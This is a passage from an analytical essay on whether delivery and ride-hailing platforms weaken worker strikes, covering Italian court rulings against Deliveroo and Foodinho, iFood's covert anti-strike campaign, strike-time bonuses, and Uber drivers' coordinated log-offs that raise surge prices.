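Some legal scholars have taken Deliveroo's side on this point. Puccetti and Tosi, in an article discussed in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), argue that logging in together and delivering nothing is the most effective way for riders to strike. Purificato replies that riders invented this tactic because ordinary strikes had become impractical. Platforms sign up more riders than they need, so they can quickly replace anyone who stays at home.

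Puccetti and Tosi may well be right about the tactic, since an order that ten riders refuse in turn will reach the customer later than one that goes straight to a willing rider. But whether the tactic is safe for strikers depends on how the company calculates their scores. Deliveroo said that refusing orders did not affect a rider's statistics, whereas refusing them does lower a DoorDash courier's acceptance rate. Riders therefore need to know the company's formula before they can choose the safest way to strike.

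### Indirect discrimination and "belief"

Under Italian law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule can put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if the employer doesn't intend it. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

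The law that the unions used covers religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but does not list strikers as a protected group. To include them, Zompì relied on a 2020 ruling by Italy's Supreme Court, which had interpreted "belief" broadly enough to cover union membership and participation in union activity.

According to Purificato, Puccetti and Tosi dispute that this protection extends to people who take part in a strike. Purificato disagrees, because striking is one of the main ways union members defend their interests, so protecting membership alone would leave much of what unions do unprotected. This argument seems convincing for a union member who answers a strike call, but less so for a rider who joins a log-off only to get another euro per delivery and has no particular views about unions. The order protects that rider too, by treating participation itself as an expression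 of belief.

Deliveroo treated riders who missed a session for a trivial reason the same as those who were striking, ill or looking after a sick child. The unions called the software "blind" to these differences. Deliveroo preferred the word "unconscious", and the company told the court that it did not know the riders' reasons and did not want to know them.

Madelli's testimony undermined that position. He said Deliveroo did consider the reason for an absence when an accident prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. In those cases, staff could run a program that simulated attendance, so the rider's statistics did not change. Zompì inferred that Deliveroo could have made the same correction for strikers and had made a "conscious choice" not to.

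People at Deliveroo had decided which absences to excuse, and strikes were not among them, which makes it harder to describe the harm as an accident. But they may have left strikes out without intending to weaken them. They may not have thought about strikes, or may have considered a self-employed rider's reasons for being absent none of their business, which is roughly what the company argued in court.

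The unions also alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking just as riders began organising their first stoppages, in 2017 and 2018. The order records this claim but makes no finding on it, since indirect discrimination does not depend on motive. If Deliveroo introduced the ranking to prevent stoppages, it was a managerial decision that software carried out. The timing alone is weak evidence of that motive, because a growing delivery company would want to reduce missed shifts anyway.

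Fassina (2021), in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*, calls the ranking a new form of disciplinary power that monitors riders and punishes them by taking away work. Fassina heads the legal office of CGIL, the confederation whose unions brought the case. The description applies whatever Deliveroo's motive was, since riders could lose work for missing a session.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, classes the Bologna case as direct discrimination on union grounds, although Zompì had expressly called it indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, whereas indirect discrimination can result from a neutral rule. Zompì's label fits the evidence better, because Deliveroo's formula treated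 a sick rider no better than a striker.

### The award and the appeal

On 31 December 2020, Zompì declared the booking system discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. She also ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and an extract in *La Repubblica*, a national newspaper.

Zompì did not order Deliveroo to stop using the ranking, because the company had already dropped it on 2 November. She rejected Deliveroo's argument that this left nothing to decide, since the unions also wanted damages and a ruling on the ranking's past use, and the company still denied wrongdoing. Wray's *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm* reports that Deliveroo's Italian general manager, Matteo Sarzana, said afterwards that he did not share her view and that the system was no longer in use.

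It is unclear whether a higher court has reviewed the order. *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a manual by NIdiL CGIL, one of the unions that sued, reports that the Bologna Court of Appeal upheld the order on 14 December 2023. But WageIndicator's *Deliveroo convicted of anti-union behaviour* (2023) describes a ruling by the same court in the same month as concerning a different dispute, in which Deliveroo had told riders to accept a collective agreement with UGL, a rival union, or lose their work.

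The case number in the manual suggests that Deliveroo filed the appeal in 2023, more than two years after the booking order. A Bologna judge ruled against the company over the UGL agreement that same year, so the two cases may be confused in the manual.

### Evidence of actual harm to strikers

Fava (2021), an employment lawyer, objects in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo* that the court condemned Deliveroo for harm that might have occurred. Fava points out that the order cites no rider who actually suffered discrimination, and that riders had brought no such claims while the system was in use. The unions' lawyer, Carlo De Marchis, agreed that no particular rider was behind the suit. Wray reports that he considered this a strength because the ruling applied to all riders.

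De Marchis has the better legal argument, because unions can sue over collective discrimination without naming a victim. But determining whether the ranking weakened strikes requires evidence about real strikes, and the order contains little of it.

Prisco's fall from 86% to 81% shows that the penalty was real, but it followed late cancellations, and the order does not give his reason for cancelling. The most relevant testimony came from Silvia Simoncini, a union official, who said that whenever her union proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. This is direct evidence that the ranking made strikes harder to organise, but it comes from an interested witness repeating what others told her. There is also no way to tell how many riders would have joined without the ranking.

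Zompì wrote that unidentified riders had suffered harm. She inferred this from the way the system worked, which is reasonable, since a striker who missed a booked session was bound to lose reliability. Comparing strikers' bookings before and after a stoppage in Deliveroo's records could have shown how much work they lost as a result, but the order contains no such figures.

### Foodinho's excellence score

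Three years later, on 17 November 2023, a second Italian court, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023), ruled on a similar system at Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" with four components: customer reviews, the number of deliveries in the last 28 days, work around dinner time at weekends and on holidays, and no-shows (failing to check in for a booked slot). Riders with higher scores could book slots earlier, as at Deliveroo.

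Foodinho argued that no-shows made up only 5% of the score, that slots rarely filled up, and that riders could strike without penalty by checking in and then refusing orders. The judge, Fabio Montalto, answered that a disadvantage counts even if it is rare, and that choosing one's hours first is valuable in itself. He also held that a company can't tell workers how to strike. He compared refusing orders after check-in to going to work and doing nothing, and a no-show to staying at home. Both are lawful ways to strike, so the no-show component discriminated against strikers.

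With a weight of 5%, this penalty would usually be small. If a rider's no-show component fell from 100 to 80, the total score would drop by one point. Striking on a Saturday evening would probably lower the score more through two other components, because the rider would make fewer deliveries and miss hours of high demand. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that recent work counted for more, so the effect might be greatest in the first weeks after a strike.

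Montalto found both of those components discriminatory too, but not because of strikes. He was concerned about riders who are older, disabled or caring for relatives, and about Jewish riders who can't work on Saturdays.

The evidence of harm was no stronger than in Bologna. The unions presented no specific incidents and named no riders, and Montalto accepted that they were alleging only potential discrimination. But according to his judgment, Foodinho's riders had already held strikes, in which they checked in and refused deliveries. The score had evidently not stopped them from striking, though it may have influenced how they did it. Riders could also have chosen this tactic because it disrupts deliveries more.

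Montalto awarded the unions €40,000. He ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination and, after consulting the unions, to draw up a plan to remove its effects. He refused to add a fine for each day of delay because complying would require the company to reorganise much of its work.

Italy's data protection authority has also fined Foodinho twice. The first fine, in June 2021, was €2.6 million. The authority also told the company to check that its algorithms for booking slots and assigning orders did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). NIdiL CGIL's manual goes further and states that the authority found the scoring penalised riders for striking.

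The second fine, in November 2024, was €5 million. According to NIdiL CGIL, the violations included tracking riders when they were not working, using facial recognition without adequate safeguards, and automatically disconnecting riders who had no way to contest the decision. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the authority also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of reputation systems based on customer feedback. Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *Business and human rights*. These are serious findings about how the company managed riders, but they don't measure any effect on strikes.

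### Why the cases say little about learning

Fava, Wray and others use the name "Frank" for the algorithm that the Bologna court condemned. Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program that assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics. The ruling concerned the booking system, and Zompì made no finding about how Frank chose riders, whether it learned from data, or whether it treated former strikers differently.

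Everything known about Deliveroo's booking statistics is consistent with a fixed rule that counts missed sessions and evenings worked. The unions complained that the software penalised missed sessions whatever the reason, including lawful absences such as strikes and illness. They did not claim that it changed after a strike. Their complaint is evidence against a learned response, which would treat strikes differently from other absences.

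Because Deliveroo did not explain its calculations, nobody outside the company can completely rule out a learned component. But a fixed rule is enough to explain every effect the witnesses described.

Foodinho also used two systems. LexBlog's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms* (2021) distinguishes the excellence score, which governed access to slots, from Jarvis, an algorithm that assigned orders. If either company had software that learned to pass over strikers, it would more likely be the program that assigned orders. A low booking score could hide this effect, because a rider who gets few slots will also get few orders, however fairly the other program assigns them.

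Unions have continued to ask for details. In December 2025, the Palermo court found that Foodinho had still not told them how much each component of the score counted, how the components interacted, or which took precedence. According to NIdiL CGIL, the court did not require the company to disclose the mathematical formula. If the formula is fixed, knowing the weights would let a union estimate how much a missed shift lowers a worker's score. The weights would be less useful if engineers regularly retrain the software, because a list from January could be wrong by March.

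## The view that managers make the decisions

Unions usually announce a log-off in advance, so a company's staff can know about it days before the dispatch system can detect it. Staff can raise pay for that evening, hire more couriers, block accounts or write to restaurants. On this view, the software only carries out their decisions, much as a payroll program carries out a pay cut.

There is good evidence that people acting for delivery companies have tried to weaken strikes. It is much harder to establish how many of the pay changes strikers notice are managers' decisions. A courier who sees a few extra reais on the screen can't tell whether a manager or a formula added them.

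### iFood's covert campaign

The best-documented response did not involve the dispatch system. In July 2020 couriers in 13 Brazilian states held a strike known as the Breque dos Apps ("hit the brakes on the apps"). Their demands included higher minimum pay per delivery and an end to unjustified suspensions. Eight days later a Facebook page called Não Breca Meu Trampo ("don't hit the brakes on my work") appeared, apparently run by couriers who opposed striking.

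Agência Pública's *The hidden marketing machine behind Brazil's food delivery giant* (2022) traced the page to marketing agencies working for iFood, the country's largest meal-delivery company. Its reporters drew on more than 30 documents, a recorded video call and interviews with people who had worked on the campaign. One former employee said the aim was to soften the strike's impact and disrupt the couriers' organising.

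The first agency, Benjamim Comunicação, brought in a second, Social Qi, in January 2021. According to the documents, Social Qi took over the page and created at least two more pages and eight fake accounts. Staff wrote in couriers' slang, included grammatical mistakes, and based the posts partly on daily reports about what couriers were discussing in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. On strike days, staff posed as couriers and replied to people who had tweeted in support of the strikers.

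In April 2021 a Social Qi employee posing as a courier went to a real demonstration and hung up a banner demanding Covid vaccines for delivery workers. A former employee said the campaign used this demand to argue that couriers should want a vaccine so they could keep working, and that striking was pointless. National media reported the demand as the strikers' own.

All three companies denied responsibility. iFood told Agência Pública it did not condone fake profiles and had never had a commercial relationship with Social Qi. Benjamim said iFood had hired it for opinion research and monitoring, and that it had not approved Social Qi's ideas. Social Qi said it had only made proposals.

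Federal and labour prosecutors then investigated, and all three companies signed a settlement, which Brasil de Fato's *Tras denuncias y presiones iFood firma acuerdo de derechos laborales* (2023) reported in July. According to Brasil de Fato, the prosecutors found that the companies had acted to stop the couriers' mobilisation. iFood agreed to put R$6 million into research and projects on subjects such as its relations with couriers and the digital marketing industry. The companies also had to publish a joint statement about the facts and workers' right to strike, run a publicity campaign on the public's right to information, and set up a human rights compliance programme with an independent outsider.

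So people planned this response, although it is unclear who at iFood approved it. The campaign isn't evidence that iFood also used its dispatch system against strikers. None of the settlement's reported terms specifically covers how the company assigns or prices orders.

### Bonuses in striking cities

There is less evidence about iFood's pay during strikes. In September 2021 couriers in São José dos Campos struck for six days, at the time the longest such strike in Brazil. Giovanaz (2021) reports that they went back to work after iFood promised to keep a local R$3 promotion until 28 September and to meet the organisers that day. A promise made to strikers in return for a truce is a managerial decision. It was also cheaper for the company than raising the minimum fee, since a promotion can expire.

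A month later, couriers in Jundiaí and Paulínia were on strike over the minimum fee, then R$5.31 a delivery. On Wednesday 13 October, iFood offered an extra R$5 for each delivery at dinner time in both cities, according to Moncau (2021). That nearly doubled the minimum, to R$10.31, for couriers who worked that evening. iFood said it respected the right to demonstrate and was seeking dialogue, but it did not mention the bonus in the statement Moncau quotes.

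A manager may well have ordered this bonus to break the strike, but a program that raises pay when couriers are scarce could also have triggered it by dinner. At lunchtime that day, every restaurant in Jundiaí's two shopping centres appeared as closed in the delivery apps, and the strike in Paulínia had already lasted five days. It would help to know whether iFood offered the same R$5 in nearby cities without a strike.

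In February 2022, Brasil de Fato described promotions during strikes as iFood's usual way of demobilising couriers. The article does not compare strike days with other busy days, when iFood might offer promotions too.

Before the national strike of 31 March and 1 April 2025, Tribuna de Minas reported similar complaints from couriers, who accused the platforms of paying bonuses to discourage people from joining. It gave no amounts. If an app offers a bonus on Friday for the following Monday, scarcity pricing has no shortage to react to yet, so someone must have entered the bonus, or a forecast must have predicted a busy Monday for another reason. If the bonus appears only on Monday evening, when couriers are already missing, the software could have produced it alone. It isn't clear from the couriers' complaint which of these happened.

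Strikers in about 60 cities demanded that iFood raise the minimum fee from R$6.50 to R$10. iFood refused on the first day, according to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2025). Four weeks later it announced an increase of R$1 for motorcycle couriers and R$0.50 for cyclists, according to Brasil de Fato. Managers made this decision too, and it partly met the strikers' demand. But a couriers' representative had said before the strike that iFood was already considering increases for that year, so the strike may have affected only the size or date of the increase.

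### Blocked accounts and a cancelled bonus

Most iFood couriers sign up directly with the platform. The rest work fixed shifts for contractors known as logistics operators, which hold the passwords to their couriers' accounts and can deactivate those accounts. During a strike in Atibaia in October 2021, a contractor's supervisor suspended three strikers' accounts in retaliation, according to Brasil de Fato's February 2022 article. The couriers would have seen only that their accounts had stopped working, which an automatic penalty could also have caused.

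Another report suggests that such pressure could come from iFood itself. In a leaked recording described by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2021), a person who seems to be an iFood administrator tells someone who is probably a contractor to pressure couriers not to join a strike in Rio de Janeiro on 18 July 2021. If the recording is what it appears to be, it is direct evidence of a managerial decision.

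In *India*, Choudhary (2025) reports an accusation from Varanasi that the grocery-delivery company Blinkit blocked workers' IDs after a protest over pay and working hours. A manager could have ordered this, but a rule that blocks anyone who misses enough shifts, whatever the reason, would have the same result. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether Blinkit also blocked workers who had missed as many shifts without protesting.

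Paulo Lima, known as Galo, who became a leading figure in the Brazilian couriers' movement, told Agência Pública in June 2020 that he had not received an order for a month. He compared this to a "shadow ban", in which a platform restricts an account without telling its owner. The national strike can't have caused this, because it took place in July, but Galo had already published viral videos about the apps and started a petition that attracted more than 300,000 signatures.

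A lower predicted acceptance rate would normally reduce a courier's offers without ending them. A month without any offers looks more like a block on the account, imposed by a person or an automatic rule, though it could also be a technical fault. Agência Pública reports that other strikers' earnings also fell, but gives no records of their orders.

Companies can also change pay for everyone after a strike. In November 2019, days after workers for the American grocery-delivery company Instacart went on strike, the company ended a $3 bonus for orders with a five-star rating. Instacart said the bonus had not meaningfully improved quality. People evidently made this decision, but their motive is less clear. Workers who had ignored the strike also lost the bonus, so the cut would have been a poor way to punish individual strikers. It could still have discouraged another strike by making workers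 think this one had cost them the bonus.

### New Year's Eve in India

Two Indian unions called strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025 over pay, safety and working conditions. New Year's Eve is one of the busiest nights of the year for delivery companies, so workers logging off then could do them a lot of damage.

On the day of the second strike, Zomato offered couriers 120 to 150 rupees per order between 6 p.m. and midnight, and up to 3,000 rupees over the whole day. Its rival Swiggy advertised up to 2,000 rupees for the same six hours and up to 10,000 across two days. These figures come from NDTV's *Zomato, Swiggy Hike Gig Workers' Payout Amid Strike Call*, a story by the news agency PTI that relies largely on unnamed sources. The Free Press Journal's *Food Delivery Platforms Offer Extra Incentives To Avoid New Year 2026 Strike* puts Zomato's daily maximum at 4,000 rupees. A third company,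 Zepto, also raised its incentives, according to unnamed industry sources in Storyboard18's *Swiggy, Zomato step up delivery incentives amid gig worker strike* (2025).

Eternal, which owns Zomato and Blinkit, told PTI that the payouts were part of its "standard annual operating protocol during festive periods". The next day, its chief executive, Deepinder Goyal, said in Business Today's *Zomato, Blinkit hit all-time high deliveries on Dec 31, says Deepinder Goyal* (2026) that pay is always higher on New Year's Eve and that the company added nothing because of the strike.

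If Eternal is right, people at the company chose the payouts, but not in response to the strike. The unions had picked a night on which couriers would lose more than usual by staying at home. The payouts would then have weakened the strike without anyone intending it.

Eternal's explanation is plausible, because demand rises on New Year's Eve and a company needs more couriers to meet it. But the same explanation would also suit a company that had raised its usual festive pay by a third. Comparing the offers with those made in the same cities a year earlier would largely settle the question. The press reports give no figures for earlier years, but Eternal could publish the comparison.

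Zomato also temporarily waived its penalties for refusing and cancelling orders, according to unidentified PTI sources cited by Scroll.in. The sources said that this, too, was normal during festive periods. The waiver would have encouraged some couriers to log on, since they could turn down a bad order without losing money. But it would also have protected strikers who logged on and refused every order, the tactic that Deliveroo recommended to Italian riders, so a company concerned only with breaking the strike might have kept the penalties.

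The unions also made allegations that are harder to explain as normal holiday practice. After the Christmas Day strike, the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers' Union accused companies of using outside delivery agencies, paying extra incentives and reactivating dormant accounts, according to The Siasat Daily's *Nationwide delivery agents' strike causes chaos on Christmas Day*. A union leader quoted by The Free Press Journal said that companies had placed team leaders at outlets where workers had never seen them before. If these allegations are true, they support the managerial explanation much better than the bonuses do, because software can send a bonus but people have to hire an agency or send a team leader. However, both accounts come from the unions, and companies might also want extra supervisors on their busiest night.

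It is also hard to say how much the payouts weakened the strike. Goyal reported that more than 450,000 couriers had delivered over 7.5 million orders, a record for the two Eternal companies. The unions estimated that almost 170,000 workers had taken part in the strike across all platforms, and Scroll.in cites a report of disruption in several cities. These claims are compatible, because a growing company can set a record during a strike and still deliver fewer orders than it would have without one.

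Goyal gave some of the credit to local police, who he said had kept "miscreants" in check. Deliveroo also responded outside the dispatch system in 2024, when it sent restaurants emails about calling the police, which someone at the company had to decide to do.

### Foodpanda's strikes in Hong Kong

Of these cases, the Foodpanda dispute comes closest to matching the claim that a dispatch system undermines strikes, because riders said their pay changed by area and by day. Ngai Keung Chan, a communication researcher, interviewed 28 riders and two labour activists about the strikes of 2021 and 2022 (Chan, 2025).

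Before 2021, Foodpanda appointed experienced riders as "captains", who trained others and passed on their complaints. One former captain told Chan that the captains calmed riders down whenever they tried to strike. The company then abolished the role and relied on support through the app, where some riders waited three or four days for an answer. Meanwhile, it kept cutting the basic fee, by about HK$1 every two weeks according to one rider.

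Riders stopped work on 13 and 14 November 2021, and their representatives met Foodpanda twice the following week. The company refused their main demand, a minimum of HK$50 an order for motorised riders and HK$30 for walkers and cyclists. It agreed to freeze the basic fee until June 2022 and to start using a new map by February to calculate distances. It also proposed a higher peak-hour bonus that depended on each rider's acceptance rate.

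Company representatives negotiated these terms face to face, so the terms were clearly decisions made by managers. The bonus, which managers offered as a concession, could make the next strike more expensive for riders, because someone who refuses every order during a log-off may lose it as well as the day's pay. Foodpanda may have wanted only to discourage refusals on ordinary evenings, but the rule would still penalize strikers because it applies whatever a rider's reason for refusing.

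Foodpanda introduced the new map on 29 September 2022, well after the promised date, and riders went on strike again in mid-October. Hong Kong Free Press quotes a spokesman for the strikers as saying that their income was at least 30% lower than a year earlier. Foodpanda replied that it had been spending 17% more on distance fees since introducing the map, and that average service fees had risen in every zone.

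Both statements could be true. Suppose a rider used to deliver 20 orders a day at HK$40 each and now delivers 13 at HK$43. The fee per order has risen, but daily income has fallen 30%, from HK$800 to HK$559. Riders told Chan that Foodpanda had recruited heavily after the first strike, which would leave fewer orders for each of them. Having more riders would also make it easier for the company to withstand a strike, and one rider thought this was its strategy. A growing company might also recruit for reasons unrelated to strikes.

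After the October strike, Foodpanda cut pay sharply in some zones but not in others. In Tuen Mun, where strikers had held a press event, Foodpanda raised pay, and riders there did not join the next strike in November, according to an interviewee whom Chan calls Alice. Chan also reports that Foodpanda raised pay on strike days once organisers announced the dates.

All four explanations could account for what happened in Tuen Mun. A manager may have raised the fee to buy off riders in a zone where support for the strike was strong. If the strike left the zone short of riders, scarcity pricing could have raised the fee, although it should have fallen again once they returned. A learning system might have raised it because higher pay in that zone had restored deliveries. A blind rule could have raised some fees and lowered others, because the new map changed the distance the company counted for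 each trip.

On the first evening of the October strike, Foodpanda said that the new payment system still needed some adjustments. Changes to zone pay in the following weeks may therefore have been corrections that the company had already planned. Managers would still have made those decisions, but perhaps to repair the system rather than to divide the strikers.

The higher pay on strike days looks more deliberate, particularly if riders saw the offers before the strike began. Chan doesn't make clear whether they did. The interviews took place between April 2023 and January 2024, at least five months after the last strike, and Chan did not check the riders' accounts against company data. He is more interested in how riders' beliefs about the algorithm affected their willingness to strike than in whether those beliefs were correct.

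That is a reasonable choice for a study of solidarity, because a rider who believes the company will pay more on Saturday to break the strike may work that day regardless of who sets the price. But the choice means the study can't support a claim that Foodpanda's algorithm was designed to defeat the strike, let alone that it learned to.

The later strikes were also weaker for reasons other than pay. Organisers estimated that riders from seven delivery zones took part in October 2022, compared with 11 the year before. Some riders felt that the negotiators in 2021 had settled without consulting them, and others were afraid of the police, who had warned demonstrators that their gatherings were illegal. Even in Tuen Mun, riders who stayed at work in November may have done so because they had already won a raise.

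### Changing who does the work

Managers can make strikes harder without responding to any particular strike. For *Disconnecting labour* (2022), Mendonça and Kougiannou studied an unnamed delivery company in a British city between February and December 2019. They interviewed 29 couriers and two managers, and observed nine meetings of a network that couriers had formed to organise.

During that time the company abolished bookable shifts, which had limited how many couriers could work at once, and let anyone log in at any time. Striking could be easier without bookings, because couriers can't lose points for missing a shift, as Deliveroo's Italian riders did. But the company also took on many more couriers, and competition for orders increased. Couriers who depended on the work stayed online longer and had less time for meetings. Some quit, including people who had held posts in the network.

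Many of the newcomers worked only occasionally and had little interest in a campaign for better conditions. Of the eight occasional couriers interviewed, three did not know the network existed and the other five deliberately avoided it. Six of the couriers in the study said they were willing to work during a collective action, and occasional couriers tended to welcome such days because they had less competition and sometimes better pay.

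One of the managers said the company changed to open login because it was simpler to run and matched the supply of couriers more closely to demand. But the same manager observed that experienced couriers led most protests, said the company wanted to move towards newer couriers, and predicted that the newer ones would "bring fewer disturbances".

This is unusually direct evidence that someone in management saw the change as a way to reduce protest. It doesn't prove that the company made the change for that reason, since a manager can welcome a side effect that nobody planned. A study of one city also can't show how much of the decline in organising was due to open login.

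iFood has moved in the opposite direction, towards fixed schedules, and couriers there suspect a similar effect. By early 2022 it had introduced bookable hours in 16 cities for couriers who sign up directly. Couriers told Brasil de Fato that once iFood knows how many people have committed to each shift, it no longer needs to offer promotions. iFood said that the bookings made work more predictable and that it did not penalise anyone who failed to log in. It also had its contractors' couriers, who could not refuse orders. An organiser in Goiânia claimed that these couriers were getting most of the orders and that the earnings of direct couriers had fallen by about half. iFood denied favouring them.

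Ya-Wen Lei, a sociologist, compared two such arrangements in *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), using 68 interviews and 87 strikes and protests in China's food-delivery industry. Some couriers worked under close supervision on what Lei calls service platforms, while others signed up individually on gig platforms and chose their own hours. Lei found that the gig couriers were more likely to protest, even though they worked alone. The software caused dissatisfaction in both groups, but on service platforms the contracts and supervisors helped contain it.

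Lei's result fits what happened at Foodpanda, where strikes followed the abolition of the captains. It is harder to reconcile with the British study, in which giving couriers more freedom over their hours weakened their organisation. The supply of workers may explain the difference. Flexible couriers who depend on the app have both grievances and a reason to act on them, but many occasional couriers can keep deliveries going while the others strike. In either case, a company can affect the chances of a strike through contracts and recruitment long before its software responds to one.

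The British company also began giving more orders to couriers on mopeds. Six of the seven moped couriers interviewed noticed an increase, while cyclists lost work. Leaders of the couriers' network said moped couriers were more likely to work during its strikes, although the moped couriers held their own protests. Mendonça and Kougiannou treat the new priority as a change by the company that divided the workforce.

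But perhaps nobody decided to favour mopeds. When couriers asked about the change, the company told them that the algorithm was always looking for the most efficient way to meet demand. The manager who had predicted fewer disturbances also described the algorithm as a "black box" that used machine learning, and said that the company did not know exactly what it learned. An algorithm optimised to shorten deliveries could start to favour mopeds for longer trips without being instructed to. Managers would then be responsible for choosing the objective and for not changing the system after couriers complained, but they would not have chosen the policy that set the two groups against each other.

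## The view that it is ordinary scarcity pricing, which can also help strikers

A pricing formula written for rainy Friday nights will also raise fares during a log-off, because there are too few drivers in both cases. Pay can therefore rise without a manager deciding to raise it and without the software having learned anything about strikes.

This explanation assumes less than the others. It doesn't require data on earlier strikes, an algorithm that optimizes over a long horizon, or a manager who has read the union's announcement. It also fits the fact that drivers sometimes log off together to raise pay, then come back to collect it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that higher pay is simply a weapon against strikers.

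### How a shortage raises the fare

An Uber fare has two parts, as Schröder and colleagues describe it. The base fare covers the pickup, the minutes and the miles. The surge fee depends on how many customers want rides and how many drivers are available. Their model uses a simple version of it:

surge fee = maximum fee × (D − S) / D

Here D is demand and S is supply, and the fee is zero when supply covers demand. The formula has no term for why supply is low.

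In the hypothetical town from earlier, 100 drivers can make 200 trips an hour, exactly as many as customers want. Suppose the maximum fee is $5 and drivers keep all of it.

| Drivers online | Trips they can make | Shortfall | Surge fee per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0% | $0 |
| 40 | 80 | 60% | $3.00 |
| 70 | 140 | 30% | $1.50 |

If 60 of 100 drivers strike, the other 40 make an extra $6 an hour. This rewards drivers for breaking the strike, but the formula would pay the same if the 60 were out sick. The incentive also shrinks as strikers return. Once 30 are back at work, the next is offered only half the original extra pay, whereas a fixed bonus would stay the same however many returned.

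Now suppose all 100 drivers log off for ten minutes. About 33 customers request rides in that time, and the fee rises to $5. If those customers wait and the software is slow to lower the fee, the first 33 drivers to accept a trip when they return each get the extra $5. The drivers lose little because the trips were only delayed, and the same formula has paid some of them extra for logging off together.

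### Switch-offs in London, Boston and Washington

In 2017, researchers from Warwick Business School and New York University reported that Uber drivers were trying to force surge pricing by logging off together. They interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from UberPeople, an online forum for drivers. In one exchange, quoted in the University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the fare surged, and said this happened every week. According to Solman's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (2017), the researchers saw such tactics as a way for drivers to regain some autonomy from the software that managed them.

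The posts are good evidence that drivers planned switch-offs, but they don't show how many drivers took part or whether fares rose. Wright (2017), a Los Angeles driver, dismissed the study in the column *Your Private Driver*. Wright had seen no sign that a mass switch-off had ever taken place, and doubted that one would work. At most a few dozen drivers had committed to one, in a city with thousands online. More than half of Uber's drivers worked under 15 hours a week and would not want to spend those hours waiting. Other drivers would pick up the customers before the fare had risen far, or the customers would wait a few minutes for it to drop. If everyone switched back on at once, the sudden supply would end the surge.

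These objections are convincing at the scale of a whole city. If 40 of 4,000 drivers log off in a market where supply just matches demand, the formula above adds five cents to the fare.

Drivers can create a shortage much more easily at an airport, where they wait together and can see who has switched off the app. Few other drivers are close enough to take the passengers, and each flight brings many customers at once. *Making a digital working class* (Robinson, 2017), based on a year of fieldwork among Uber drivers in and around Boston, describes a "strike against the algorithm" at Logan Airport, in which drivers tried to raise the fare by creating an artificial shortage.

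The best-known switch-offs are those at Reagan National Airport. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a 2019 local television report, describes a waiting lot that filled with 120 to 150 drivers before the evening rush. One of them explained the method in an interview quoted by Youn and Theodorou (2019) in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*. The drivers knew when planes landed, switched off their apps about five minutes beforehand, and switched back on once the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

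The driver also said that everyone got the surge. With 120 drivers in the lot, that would require either 120 passengers within a few minutes or an app that fixed the extra amount for each driver's next trip as soon as they came online. Otherwise the drivers at the back of the queue would have waited without getting the surge, as Wright predicted.

Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards to help prevent it. Lyft warned that drivers could lose their accounts. Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* reports that drivers from around the country had come forward with similar stories by the time the station ran a follow-up report. But the station had found no evidence of the practice at Washington's two other main airports. Drivers have reasons to keep quiet, so published reports probably miss some cases.

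Uber told the station that it can be hard to tell a manipulated price spike from a natural one. Lior Zalmanson, one of the researchers behind the 2017 study, thought that only Uber could do so with near certainty. If Uber can't distinguish them, its pricing software probably treats every shortage alike, which would support the scarcity explanation. But if Zalmanson is right, Uber could treat coordinated log-offs differently, and its "technical safeguards" may already do so.

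### Looking for switch-offs in the prices

Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of switch-offs in Uber's prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they recorded about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National Airport, fares spiked repeatedly in the late evening, even when traffic was light. The number of seats on arriving planes did not explain the spikes, which suggests that the supply of drivers was changing rather than demand.

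They then searched the other routes for similar patterns of large, frequent and sudden price changes. They found them in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, among other places, but found no significant surges in Brussels or Johannesburg. They think drivers probably caused these spikes too, but they had no data on who was online, so something else that caused brief shortages could have produced the same pattern.

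Uber had mentioned its safeguards in mid-May, about two weeks before the recordings began. If drivers were behind the spikes at Reagan National, the safeguards had not stopped them.

Schröder and colleagues argue that capping the surge fee, an obvious remedy, may fail or even backfire. A very high fare drives customers away, so drivers who switch off for too long may find no one waiting when they return. Where customers are sensitive to price, a cap keeps more of them waiting and makes switching off safer for drivers. The researchers instead suggest better public transport or shared rides, which would leave drivers with fewer customers who have no alternative.

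### Price cycles that leave drivers worse off

Drivers who force up the fare do not necessarily earn more overall. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* models one neighbourhood where drivers and customers arrive at a steady rate. The software counts the drivers who are online but not those waiting offline. It raises the price when there are too few drivers online and lowers it when there are too many, but it can only change the price gradually.

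In one example, prices run from 0 to 1, the most that any customer would pay. The best steady price for drivers and customers combined is 0.80. The drivers agree to go offline whenever the price falls to 0.30 and to return when it reaches 0.90. The price takes six units of time to rise, and more drivers arrive and wait in the meantime. When they all come online, there are far too many drivers, so the software starts cutting the price. After another six units it is back to 0.30, and the drivers go offline again.

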